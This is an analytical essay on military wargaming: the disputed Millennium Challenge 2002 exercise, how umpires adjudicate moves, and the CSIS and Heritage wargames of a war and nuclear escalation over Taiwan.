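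Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. He played a rogue general who controlled the south of a Gulf state in a scenario set in 2007. According to an article in War on the Rocks, General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win. Van Riper described what happened in a secret report to his superiors, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

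Blue had given Red until 27 July to meet eight demands, and Van Riper had twice failed to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. Couriers carried his most sensitive messages, and control towers cleared aircraft for take-off with flashing lights, so Blue had few radio signals to intercept. He then struck first, and Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that missiles sank nineteen American ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

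The control group ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group had arrived at this number by working backwards from what Blue needed to continue. The other ships returned to the game.

His report lists many more interventions. Before play began, the control group let Blue's forces sail into the Gulf without allowing Red to lay mines or fire on them from merchant ships. It barred Red from starting significant attacks at night, then changed the night rules twice, at one point letting Blue begin combat on land while Red could not. Blue also fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have owned even if the first fifty had arrived a year early.

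From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red's air-defence crews had to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. When Blue could not gather enough troops to capture four islands, the control group had Red's forces on two of them surrender. Blue also failed to find Red's general, so the control group scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

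Van Riper twice failed to get permission to use chemical weapons. The director first said that using them did not fit the general's character, and Van Riper replied that the general's official profile clearly included it. When his staff asked again, the control group said that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the game.

Van Riper graded each of these interventions by how far it would distort a judgement of the concepts, calling the changes to the night rules minimal and the scripting after 29 July very significant. He concluded that the result was "preordained" from at least 31 July and that the event had value only as training. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, call the event a "poster child" for how not to run a wargame. Anderson served on the Red team, so both accounts come from people on the side that the control group overruled.

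The organisers gave their defence at a Pentagon briefing (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Kernan said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise and did not know all of its constraints. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, Blue would have waited for the chemicals to disperse after an attack or landed somewhere else, but the real troops had no time to wait and nowhere else to go. Kernan regretted using the words "free play".

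Kernan also attributed the sinking of the fleet to the way the exercise was run. The real ships had to use training lanes near the American coast, and the simulation moved their symbols to match. This put Blue's fleet within sight of Red's shore, when the Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because the model kept firing them at civilian traffic.

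If Kernan was right, the control group had good reason to refloat the ships, and the nineteen sinkings are weak evidence of how a real fleet would do against Red's methods. The evidence for his account is mixed. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog whose author thinks the restart was justified, notes that the official report does not attribute the loss to the ships' position. Van Riper's naval expert corrected for one fault in the model, which had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, and this saved one cruiser. He apparently did not correct for the ships' position.

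The strike was flawed but still produced a finding. Major General Cash, who directed the experiment, could see both sides' information and knew that the attack was coming, but Blue's staff did not. He attributed this to a failure of operational net assessment, the intelligence system meant to let them understand Red. The command then held back that system and another of its four main concepts as not ready, which is evidence against the charge that it had rigged the game to approve its own ideas.

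The shortage of aircraft explains why the troops had to land on time, but it does not justify the scripting, because a surrender that the control group ordered cannot show that Blue's methods work. Kernan himself said that in a simulation one can stop, change the settings and run the event again. The control group could have recorded the strike as the result of one play, begun another with the fleet farther from shore, and treated the real landings as training. That would have meant separating the simulation from the live forces, although Congress had told the command to combine them.

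The command was also poorly placed to judge its own interventions. Cash told reporters that his directorate had both developed the concepts and planned the experiment that tested them. Van Riper's dated list gives the control group's changes and its reasons for them. The organisers could have published such a record with their results, but the Pentagon kept his list secret for twenty-two years.

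## How moves are judged: rules, judgement, argument and dice

Van Riper could list the control group's interventions partly because the exercise had rules that the group could change. In most strategic games, no written rule covers the moves that matter most. If Red offers a bribe to a minister in the island's government, for example, someone has to decide whether he takes it. Wargamers use the term adjudication for deciding what the players' moves achieve.

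In the Naval War College's handbook, Burns sorts adjudication in two ways. The first is by how tightly written rules bind the umpire. They may bind the umpire completely (rigid adjudication), leave room for adjustment (semi-rigid) or not exist (free). The second is by whether the players take part. In closed adjudication the control group decides alone and sends out the results, while in open adjudication the teams discuss the result together. McHugh's open and closed games are a different matter, since he was describing how much each team knows about the other. The two scales combine like this:

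| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | A program calculates losses between turns | Players read losses off a printed table |
| Semi-rigid | The umpire adjusts a table's result in the control room | The umpire adjusts it at the map and hears objections |
| Free | Experts confer in private and send each team a report | Both teams argue out the result with a facilitator |

### Rigid, semi-rigid and free

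Under rigid adjudication, the umpire takes both sides' orders, looks up the result in a table and rolls a die if the table calls for one. Burns compares this to chess. The designer decides the possible results when filling in the table, often months earlier. Any umpire with the same orders and the same roll will reach the same result, so umpires have less room for bias and analysts can compare one iteration with another. A computer can also adjudicate this way very quickly. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk about STORM, a campaign simulation that could settle thirty days of ground fighting, with up to ten brigades a side, in seconds.

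Rigid rules fail when a player tries something they don't cover, or studies the rules instead of the war. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by CNA and the Naval War College, describes an officer playing NAVTAG, a computer game the US Navy once used for training. The game ran in two-minute turns but switched to thirty-second turns when missiles were on their way. The officer kept his radars off until the turns shortened, a warning he would not have had at sea, then turned them on and fired at the incoming missiles.

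In an essay appended to the same study, Rubel describes a fault that is harder to notice. He was using a RAND simulation to judge moves in a large student game, and Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. After a long search, his staff found that the program made Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effective at night. The rule dated from before aircrews had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and had stayed in the program through every later update. The complaints exposed the error, which is a reason to take such complaints seriously even when they sound like excuses.

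In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire looks up a result in a table and may change it. Halsey Alfa, a student research group at the Naval War College, uses this method to play a naval war in the Pacific repeatedly. Craig Koerner, who teaches in the programme, says its tables draw on real operations, exercises, weapons tests, intelligence assessments and earlier games. The umpires assess every shot, and both teams can see most of the tables. But Koerner knows of no good way to model an overloaded headquarters that fails to notice one vulnerable ship among many reports.

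An umpire's judgement can affect the result more than any figure in the tables. Suppose Red fires twelve missiles at a ship, and tests show that 70 per cent of them hit if Red has found its target. The umpire thinks there is an even chance that Red's headquarters has found the ship, which gives an average of 4.2 hits. Raising the tested hit rate to 75 per cent increases the average only to 4.5, while raising the umpire's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent increases it to 6.7. If a report lists only the hits, readers can't see that most of the uncertainty came from the umpire's estimate.

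In free adjudication, the umpire has no tables, or can overrule them. The umpire considers the players' orders and expert advice, and the result is a written account of events. Burns compares the umpire to the judge of an art show. The Naval War College often uses this method because its games concern operations and strategy, for which few tables exist. An umpire can rule on any move, including the offer to the minister, but another umpire might rule differently, and neither could prove the other wrong.

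Adjudicators also have a heavy workload. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the college, said that players in one of its Global games submitted an average of 683 orders per move, which the adjudicators turned into 214 reports. In a typical game with two moves a day, adjudicators have about two hours per move, and sorting the orders can take a third of that. With 683 orders, ten adjudicators working in parallel would each have about seventy seconds per order.

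When a report contradicts what the players expected, they often conclude that the adjudicators don't understand the subject. Pellegrino calls this "SME-on-SME violence" (an SME is a subject-matter expert). He doubts that either group has the experience to settle the disagreement, since nobody at the college has ever fought off twenty bombers at sea. Some players then stop taking the game seriously, which makes their later decisions less useful as evidence.

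Open adjudication prevents some misunderstandings because players can explain what they meant. When Blue ordered its destroyer to "stay close" to the tankers, the control group had to guess the distance. In an open discussion Blue could have said two miles, but Red would have heard it. Closed adjudication keeps such details secret but leaves players guessing why their plans failed. Open adjudication also favours people who argue well, and a retired admiral may win a point because nobody wants to contradict him.

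### The matrix game

A matrix game makes this open argument more orderly. The American game designer Chris Engle devised the method in the late 1980s, and Tom Mouat, a British Army officer, later did much to spread it among military and government users. It needs few rules. On each turn a player states an action, its intended effect and the reasons it would work. The other players give reasons it would not, and the group then decides how likely the action is to succeed.

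In the third turn of the island crisis, Red announces that it will not inspect any freighter whose owner sends the cargo papers to Red's customs office in advance. Red wants most shipping companies to comply within a week, so that they seem to accept its authority. Red's player argues that delays are expensive, that companies file such papers at every port and that insurers will charge less for ships that comply. Blue's player replies that companies can have a free naval escort, and that the island may close its port to any ship that files.

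Next, five people who play neither Red nor Blue each write down the chance that Red gets this effect. They reveal their numbers all at once, without discussing them, because if the retired admiral announced "ninety" first, the others would probably move their estimates towards his. The estimates are 30, 40, 60, 60 and 90 per cent, and the game master takes the median, 60. Red succeeds on a roll of 60 or less on a hundred-sided die. The die shows 47, so most of the companies file their papers, and the next turn begins with an island government that its own suppliers have bypassed.

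The estimators state odds as numbers because words can hide disagreement. Intelligence officers call this estimative probability. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. If a group settled the island move by agreeing that success was "quite likely", it might never discover that one member meant 40 per cent and another meant 90.

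The median also limits how much one person's exaggeration can change the result. If the person who wrote 90 had written 100, the average would rise from 56 to 58, but the median would stay at 60. But if one of the two people who wrote 60 had written 10, the median would fall to 40. This is a good reason to exclude Red's and Blue's own estimates, because both players want a particular result.

Other versions set the odds differently. In the procedure on opanalytics.ca, players give only their three best reasons, and the umpire alone sets the probabilities before rolling. At the Naval Postgraduate School, according to Burns and colleagues, a matrix game may end in a consensus, an umpire's ruling, a vote, or a weighted or simple average of the estimates. Many groups skip the estimates and roll two six-sided dice, adding one for each good argument in favour of the move and subtracting one for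 each good argument against it. The move succeeds on a total of seven or more.

This last version is quick, but the odds are easy to misjudge. Two dice total seven or more 58 per cent of the time, so a move with no arguments on either side is already more likely to succeed than fail. One unanswered argument in favour raises the chance to 72 per cent, and one against lowers it to 42 per cent. Players soon learn to produce many small arguments, and the umpire has to decide which count.

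After the roll, the game master should record all five estimates and the reasons for them as well as the median, because groups with the same median can disagree by different amounts. The first group's estimates ranged from 30 to 90, so any roll from 31 to 90 would succeed by the highest estimate and fail by the lowest, and the outcome depends on whose estimate is used in 60 rolls out of 100. If another group had written 55, 60, 60, 60 and 65, the median would also be 60 and a roll of 47 would give the same result, but the choice of estimate would matter in only 10 rolls out of 100.

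The record can also suggest further research. Perhaps the person who wrote 90 once worked for a shipping company, while the one who wrote 30 was thinking of lawyers who would forbid a company to recognise Red's customs office. An analyst can look up how shipowners behaved when a government made a similar demand. Finding a question on which informed people disagree, and which might decide the outcome of a crisis, is probably more useful to the sponsor than the 60 per cent figure.

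### The same move by table and by a lone umpire

Suppose instead that the designer had written a rule for economic pressure on neutral companies before play began. The chance of success starts at 50 per cent, rises by 10 points if complying is cheap, and falls by 20 points if the rival's warships protect the companies. Both conditions apply to Red's offer, so it has a 40 per cent chance and fails on the same roll of 47. A lone umpire could decide without a die. She might think that shipowners hate delay but also fear offending Blue, and rule that about half of them file, which leaves both teams with a difficult next turn.

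| | Fixed table | Matrix game | Lone umpire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the odds | The designer, before play | Five estimators, after hearing the arguments | Nobody; the umpire picks a result |
| Chance of success | 40 per cent | 60 per cent | Not stated |
| Result | Few companies file | Most companies file | About half file |
| What an analyst can check | The rule and the roll | The arguments, estimates and roll | Whatever the umpire wrote down |

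The players now face three different crises, although Red made the same offer each time. Nobody knows which is nearest the truth. The table is less objective than it looks, because its author invented the 20-point penalty for warships. With a penalty of 10, the chance would be 50 per cent and the roll of 47 would succeed. The table's advantage is that the designer can vary the penalty from one play to the next, like the prices in a budget game.

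Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at CNA, told the forum that matrix-style argument works best with few players and new subjects, where nobody knows what numbers a model would need. It works less well when the two sides submit moves on different scales or leave out details. He also argues that more precise models do little to improve the story a game produces, because the larger error comes from players who would decide differently in real life. He thinks confidence in a ruling should grow with the number of experts and their knowledge, but that is only true if their mistakes differ. Five officers who read the same intelligence reports may write nearly identical estimates and all be wrong.

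### Adjudicators as the dominant players

In *Adjudication*, a conference talk, Stephen Downes-Martin (2011), a professor at the Naval War College, objects to the idea that adjudicators are neutral. In an ordinary battle, the umpire can use physics and the records of many small fights to work out what could happen, then roll a die to choose among those outcomes. No such records exist for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because there has never been one. The adjudicators therefore have to decide first what is possible, then which possibility occurred, and finally what each team learns about it.

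In each of these steps umpires rely on their own beliefs about how the world works, and they know little more than the players do. They are therefore players too, and the strongest in the game, because they control everyone's information. Downes-Martin asks why, if umpires have better expert advisers than the teams, those experts are not playing instead. He also distinguishes deductive games, in which the umpire rolls for the result, from inductive games, in which the umpire chooses a result that makes players face the sponsor's problem. The lone umpire who had half the shipowners file was choosing a result in this way. To choose well, she had to predict what Red and Blue would do next, which is what the sponsor had hoped to learn from them.

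Downes-Martin expects experienced people to be overconfident as adjudicators. He cites psychological research in which the least competent people rated themselves above average, and other work on successful commanders who mistook luck for control. Someone who has spent thirty years on naval strategy may sound just as sure about a cyberattack during a nuclear crisis. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2009) reports that some players in Unified Course 04, a game at the Naval War College in October 2003, claimed world-class expertise in twenty or more new concepts. Adjudicators come from the same pool of senior officers and officials as these players.

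Downes-Martin also distrusts the players' decisions. He argues that people are poor at predicting what they would do with different information, and that players must imagine a situation they are not in. Their beliefs change much more slowly than their decisions. A Blue player who regards every Red concession as a trick will probably bring that belief to a real crisis, even if he would make different moves there. He therefore wants analysts to study why players chose a move, which moves they rejected and how they read the other side's actions.

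Downes-Martin therefore recommends that analysts treat the adjudicators and their advisers as players, and collect their reasons along with everyone else's. He also recommends that designers build the game around signals, so that analysts can compare the message a team meant to send with the one its opponent received. The Naval War College followed the second recommendation in a 2009 nuclear game. For each move, analysts recorded what a team wanted its adversary to do and what the adversary then did. They also recorded each side's beliefs about itself and its opponent. They did not analyse the adjudicators in this way, although Downes-Martin thought the design could easily have included them.

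In the island crisis, Red sent half its missile launchers back to barracks to signal restraint, and the control group left the move out of Blue's briefing. Under Downes-Martin's scheme, the analysts would record what Red meant and note that Blue received no signal. They would then ask the controllers what they believed Blue's satellites could see, and whether they had wanted the crisis to continue. Without that last question, the missed signal would look like a result of how Red and Blue behaved, when it may reflect what the controllers wanted.

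Research that Downes-Martin relies on weakens his argument. To show that people cannot predict their own decisions, he quotes a passage that begins with the claim that they "are not aware of the reasons that move them". If so, the reasons players give to analysts are unreliable as well. He sees part of the problem, since he warns in one slide against using people's statements about their beliefs directly. Comparing signals sent with signals received helps, because analysts can infer a belief from a misreading that the player never noticed. But he offers the claim that beliefs carry over from a game to a real crisis as a hypothesis, and the 2009 game did not test it, since nobody observed the same people in a real nuclear crisis.

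Calling players' decisions useless is also too strong. A player who sees a report and orders a ship to sail is making a choice under artificial conditions, not predicting one. Those conditions probably matter less for a staff officer doing familiar work than for a professor playing a president. The abstract of the published version, *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013), limits the complaint to games meant to explore new problems about which there is little experience, so a class learning how convoys work can still use an ordinary umpire.

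### The hand wave

Downes-Martin's first remedy is impossible if the control group keeps no record of its rulings. Weuve and colleagues count this failure to keep records among the "pathologies" of wargames, meaning reasons why a game fails to meet objectives it could have met. The worst habit is what Rubel calls the "hand wave", in which an umpire allows something that breaks the rules or the laws of physics, usually because he is looking at events from too far away to notice. In Rubel's example, the umpires let a Marine brigade join up with its equipment at sea, although nobody had shown that this was possible, and they didn't work out the supplies it would need.

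A hand wave is sometimes justified. A game about the 2040s has to assume that some equipment that doesn't exist yet will work. A hand wave does harm when nobody writes the assumption down and the sponsor's report presents the brigade's success as a finding. Rubel recommends that the game director make umpires list the major assumptions behind their rulings, so that analysts can trace an event back and decide whether to draw any conclusion from it. In the first turn of the island crisis, the entry might read "Assumed that neither captain would give way; no evidence for this." Anyone who later used the game to argue that escorts cause collisions would have to address that assumption.

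Players need umpires to explain some of their rulings too. Rubel describes umpires who report a team's losses as a percentage and refuse to say more, telling commanders who ask for reasons to keep out of "the tactical weeds". Sometimes the umpires can't explain a ruling. Controllers may defend the silence as the fog of war, but Rubel rejects this because a real commander who lost a third of his aircraft could ask the surviving pilots what had happened. A player who gets no explanation makes a worse decision next time, and the analyst may blame the player's judgement.

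A ruling can shift a decision from the players to the control group. At the 2022 forum, the political scientist Reid Pauly, who had studied the records of Cold War games, described one of the few in which players used nuclear weapons. The team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency, and the control group apparently carried it out without checking with the team again. A listener objected that drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. If he was right, the game is poor evidence that those players would have ordered a nuclear strike, because the control group took the last step.

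The Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) applies the idea of wargame pathologies to games about cyber operations, drawing partly on its authors' own early mistakes. Cyber games seem especially prone to hand waves, since few players can judge whether a piece of code would have shut down a port.

### When the data are missing

More rules and more computing would not necessarily cure most of these faults. Staff at the Naval War College, replying in War on the Rocks to critics who wanted both, argued that more technology does not by itself make a game's analysis more rigorous. They were defending their own methods, but Rubel's example of the night-flying aircraft supports their point, because the program consistently applied a wrong rule for years.

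Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, gives a more specific reason to keep human umpires. A program can count losses, but a good plan often avoids trading losses and attacks whatever the enemy cannot do without. An umpire therefore has to judge whether the player has correctly worked out what the enemy wants and what would make him stop. Turnitsa thought this too complex for a game system to assess and favoured giving human staff better tools. Some designers have since handed such rulings to language models, which can at least read a player's reasons, but the rules they apply are unwritten, as they are with human umpires.

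Pellegrino says that an expert who judges moves freely is still applying rules, but ones built up from personal experience that nobody else can read. Major Raymond made the same complaint about free umpires in 1881. When data are missing, the umpire and the author of a rules table are therefore both guessing. The umpire can fit the guess to an unexpected move, while the table's author can show the guess to others and change it.

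Which advantage matters more depends on what the sponsor wants to know. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory matches its adjudication to the purpose of each game. When it wants to discover problems or explore an idea, a plausible result is enough to get the players thinking. When it compares two kinds of equipment, the tables must represent both accurately, and the staff change one thing at a time. The laboratory rarely runs games to test a plan in detail, and passes most such questions to simulations or experiments.

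By this reasoning, a first game about the island should leave Red's offer to the shipowners to argument or an umpire, because the designers don't yet know which moves players will invent. If the offer keeps coming up in later games, they can write a rule for it, with the five estimates as a starting range. They could play once with a 30 per cent chance and again with a 90 per cent chance. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, used written combat rules of this kind in its games about an invasion of Taiwan, although it is far easier to write a table for sinking ships than for persuading shipowners.

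## Games played many times: war over Taiwan and in the Baltic

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) designed a wargame to find out whether China could conquer Taiwan by invading it in 2026, and what losses each side would suffer. Its team wrote about 70 pages of combat rules for the umpires and played the game 24 times with different players and assumptions.

Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran the project and describe it in *The First Battle of the Next War*. One of their plays is a good argument for repeating a game. The Chinese player tried to defend China's coast while invading Taiwan, and lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. Anyone who had watched only that play would have thought an invasion hopeless, but other Chinese teams chose better strategies and did much better.

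### Rules that carry over from one play to the next

The players in this game command armed forces but don't lead governments. They can't declare war, surrender or use nuclear weapons, because the team settles every political question beforehand by choosing the scenario.

Each turn covers three and a half days, so a group can play about three weeks of war in one day. Each counter represents 24 fighters, four submarines or a group of warships. The counters move on a map of the western Pacific divided into hexagons about 600 kilometres across, and ground troops fight on a separate map of Taiwan. To save time, the team calculated China's opening bombardment in advance. In every game, this bombardment destroys most of Taiwan's navy and cripples its air force.

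The team based its rules on two kinds of evidence. It drew some from past operations, such as the number of troops that China can land, which depends on an analysis of Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands. It calculated others from the performance of each weapon, such as the number of ballistic missiles needed to cover an airfield. Past operations reflect the effects of confusion and fear, which weapons tests leave out, but there is no precedent for hundreds of accurate ballistic missiles landing on defended bases.

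The choice of evidence can change a rule a great deal. In *Assassin's Mace*, a game that American war colleges use for teaching, a modern fighter attacks by rolling a twelve-sided die and shoots down its opponent on a seven or more, a 50 per cent chance. Cancian and colleagues point out that air forces have usually lost less than 1 per cent of their aircraft per sortie, and about 2 per cent in the Battle of Britain. One attack may represent more than one sortie, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks, but the team wanted a rule it could trace to recorded evidence.

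Cancian and colleagues used nearly the same rules from the first play to the last, though they say the rules were the same throughout. They adjusted details when players with experience in the Pacific corrected them, for instance by adding American submarines that constantly patrol the Philippine Sea.

### How a missile gets through

The rule for supersonic missiles fired at warships shows how the team worked. A ship's radar can't see a missile flying five metres above the water until it is about 20 kilometres away, and at 2,400 kilometres an hour the missile covers that distance in 30 seconds. The defenders therefore have one chance to shoot, and they fire two interceptors at each missile. If each interceptor hits 70 per cent of the time, both miss 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The team then put this figure together with three others:

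| Stage | Missiles that get past it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and flight | 85% | American cruise missiles in the 1991 Gulf War |
| Two interceptors | 9% | Missile tests and published estimates |
| Jamming and last-ditch defences | 30% | Past attacks on warships that had no interceptors |
| Final guidance | 90% | Past attacks on undefended civilian ships |

The team also assumed a 5 per cent chance that the attacker makes a disastrous mistake, such as aiming at the wrong patch of sea, and a 5 per cent chance that the defender makes one. It combined all this into one roll of a twenty-sided die for every 25 missiles. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 one hit, 14 to 17 two hits, and 18 or 19 three hits. A 20 destroys the whole group of ships.

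In the team's example, 24 Chinese bombers fire 96 missiles at two American destroyers and a cruiser. The umpire rolls four times and gets 13, 3, 15 and 2, which gives three hits, one on each ship. All three ships are sunk or out of action. Under this rule, the chance that four such salvoes leave every ship untouched is less than one in a hundred.

The team's published steps don't quite match the die. Multiplying the four percentages gives each missile about a 2 per cent chance of hitting, so a salvo of 25 should miss entirely about 59 times in 100, but the die gives a complete miss 30 times in 100. The steps would match the die almost exactly if the last-ditch defences let through 70 per cent of the missiles, rather than the 30 per cent the text implies. The text may contain an error, or the team may have used a step that it did not describe. If the umpires used the die, ordinary salvoes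 scored about twice as many hits as the published percentages imply.

The CSIS team thought a 70 per cent success rate for an interceptor was optimistic. An analysis of attacks since 1967 found that 34 of 124 missiles, or 27 per cent, hit warships that were alert and defending themselves, while in the CSIS base case about 7 per cent of supersonic missiles hit. The team therefore wrote an excursion in which 25 per cent of all missiles hit, or about six from a salvo of 25. This change hurts China more than the United States, because China has far more ships within range. Assuming that ship defences work well therefore favours China, although it looks generous to the American navy.

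### The base case and its excursions

In the base case, before China lands, it mobilises for 30 days and the United States for 14. Taiwan's army reacts immediately and American forces fight from the start. Japan lets American aircraft fly from their bases on its territory and joins the war if China attacks those bases or Japan's own. The team thought each of these assumptions more likely than its alternatives. It played the base case three times.

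The team counted 25 uncertain assumptions. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 33.5 million combinations, so the team had to choose which assumptions to change. It picked those that were least certain or seemed likely to matter most, and usually changed several at once. This tests more assumptions in the same number of plays, but makes their effects harder to separate. If Taiwan does badly in a play where the Americans mobilise late and Taiwanese troops react slowly, there is no way to tell from that play alone which of the two was responsible.

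The players also differ between plays. Cancian and colleagues give the example of two plays with the same assumptions except for the competence of Taiwan's army. One team fired its missiles as fast as it could, and the other saved them. An analyst who compared the two totals might wrongly conclude that better infantry reduces missile use. Cancian and colleagues therefore treat their loss figures as illustrations and rely on their own judgement, formed over many plays, about the effect of each assumption.

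The plays also helped the team choose what to vary. After several plays, the team noticed that the result depended heavily on the JASSM-ER, an American cruise missile that the Air Force has in large numbers and that was designed mainly for fixed targets on land. The team went back to the published evidence on whether this missile could hit a moving ship and found it unclear. The team assumed that it could in the base case and that it could not in all 18 pessimistic excursions, which favour China.

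| | Base case | Pessimistic excursions | Optimistic excursions | Taiwan fights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | 3 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Chinese defeats | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Stalemates | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese victories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chinese troops ashore at the end | 30,000 | 43,000 | 22,000 | 165,000 |
| US and Japanese aircraft lost | 382 | 645 | 290 | none |
| Chinese aircraft lost | 155 | 327 | 18 | 240 |
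| US and Japanese ships lost | 43 | 28 | 24 | none |
| Chinese ships lost | 138 | 113 | 129 | 34 |

The troop numbers and losses are averages for each group. One further play, which China won, brings the total to 25, but CSIS counts 24 and does not explain the difference.

In the base case, Chinese troops always got ashore, but American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles sank at least 90 per cent of the large ships that supplied them. In two plays the landing force ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third the Chinese captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it. The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every play of the base case. About nine in ten of the aircraft the defenders lost were on the ground, crowded onto a few bases, when Chinese missiles hit them. Cancian and colleagues estimate that in three weeks of this war the United States would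 suffer about half as many casualties as it did in twenty years in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The stalemates are provisional because most plays stopped after three or four weeks of war, when the staff judged who was ahead. They thought seven of the 14 stalemates were moving against China and three in its favour, and could not tell which way the other four were going. A real war would have continued for months beyond the period the games covered, and its result would have depended on whether Taiwan could bring in ammunition faster than China could repair captured ports.

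American losses in the pessimistic plays averaged 484 aircraft. They ranged from 90 to 774, mostly because of the teams' choices. Some teams rushed reinforcements to bases near Taiwan and lost them in huge numbers, while others held them back. A commander could learn more from that range than from the average.

### What the result depends on

Taiwan's own resistance matters most, because if Taiwan surrenders early, no other factor in the game matters. The team never varied that resistance. American help is the second most important factor. In the game played without it, Chinese troops advanced slowly up the west coast and took the presidential palace in Taipei after ten weeks.

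Japan's decision about its bases is almost as important. American fighters can't do much from Guam, which is too far away and within reach of Chinese missiles. The team tested this with a scenario called Ragnarok. None of the pessimistic plays had given China a clear victory, so the designers asked what China would need to win. They concluded that Japan would have to stay neutral and China would also have to find a way to neutralise the American bombers. China won that play, and the United States lost four carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers and 15 submarines.

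The last condition is a large stock of long-range missiles that can hit ships. In every play of the base case, American forces fired all of their roughly 450 purpose-built anti-ship missiles within a week, then relied heavily on the JASSM-ER. When the team took away the JASSM-ER's ability to hit ships and changed nothing else, the Chinese fleet was sunk more slowly, but China still did not win. The skill of American pilots made little difference because so few of the aircraft were destroyed in the air.

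Some of these findings come more from the rules than from the play. For example, Cancian and colleagues point out that no players were needed to calculate that China has enough ballistic missiles to cover the parking areas of Japan's military airfields. Players contribute to the findings when they react to one another, as when a Chinese team that is losing its fleet turns its missiles on the air bases earlier.

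China never clearly won when Taiwan resisted and the United States fought from Japanese bases. This is strong evidence about the game, because the teams tried many strategies and the designers kept making the assumptions more pessimistic. It is weaker evidence about a war, because every play used the same rules. If those rules overstate how quickly ships sink off a beach, repeating the game will not expose the mistake. The RAND program that treated night-flying aircraft as nearly useless had the same problem.

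### Why the Pentagon's games go worse

American officials have described much worse results from secret games. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an American concept had "failed miserably" in one of them. Clinton Hinote, an Air Force general, said his service had been losing its games, and losing them faster.

Cancian and colleagues give several reasons why such remarks are hard to compare with their findings. The Pentagon often sets its games far in the future, sometimes by twenty years, to help decide which weapons to buy. It tends to choose difficult cases to find the limits of its forces. An official who speaks of losing may not mean that China took Taiwan. Many of the results that reach the press also support something the agency running the game wants to buy. These are reasonable guesses, but outsiders can't test them while the scenarios remain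 secret.

The authors also deny that classified data would have changed their results. The Air Force's classified tests predicted that one air-to-air missile would hit 92 per cent of the time, but in Vietnam it hit 13 per cent of the time. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties because they assumed Iraqi troops were as skilled as Soviet troops. Analysts without access to classified data predicted fewer, based on how Arab armies had fought Israel.

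These cases show that secret data can be wrong, but that isn't enough to support CSIS's argument. Classified tests might well settle whether the JASSM-ER can hit a moving ship, which by the team's own account affects how fast the invasion fails. CSIS's advantage is that outsiders can see where its data falls short.

### Nuclear weapons

The invasion game excluded nuclear weapons, though its base case ends with a nuclear power losing its fleet and tens of thousands of soldiers. CSIS later studied the risk of nuclear use with the Wargaming Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), funded by the Defense Department. According to CSIS's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, the danger was "gambling for resurrection", or using nuclear weapons to rescue a failing campaign. Three plays ended in a nuclear holocaust. American diplomacy did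 much more than nuclear threats to dissuade the Chinese side, and the team concluded that the United States must be ready to offer its opponent a face-saving way out, even while winning.

Taipei Times (2024) reported that adding American nuclear weapons beyond those already planned had little effect on the Chinese side's willingness to use its own. The team did not measure how likely either country is to use nuclear weapons, so the three catastrophes are not an estimate of that likelihood. The finding about extra weapons is only as good as the players' judgment of what Chinese leaders fear, which cannot be worked out from tables of hit rates.

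In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, held a much smaller tabletop exercise called Azure Dragon, described in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026). The organisers set it in 2030, three weeks into a major war over Taiwan, and then introduced nuclear escalation. China began with an advantage in non-strategic nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in the region where the fighting takes place. Keay and Peters conclude that such an advantage limits the other side's options, and that rough equality in numbers and types cancels that advantage.

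The design can support the claim that players in the weaker position felt short of options. It cannot show how likely a limited nuclear war is, since the organisers wrote the nuclear escalation into the scenario. The claim about equality is harder to support, because China held the advantage in the game. Testing it would require several groups to play both this version and one with equal arsenals. The stated purpose of the exercise was to find gaps in American military capabilities, which made it more likely to find some.

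Heritage used data from the exercise to run a series of AI simulations. Keay and Peters's *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (2026), a companion brief based on these simulations, concludes that a limited nuclear war could settle into a fragile balance in which both sides have reasons to escalate and reasons to avoid all-out war. Researchers can easily simulate many variations of a scenario, but simulations that start from one exercise's data also carry over its assumptions, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

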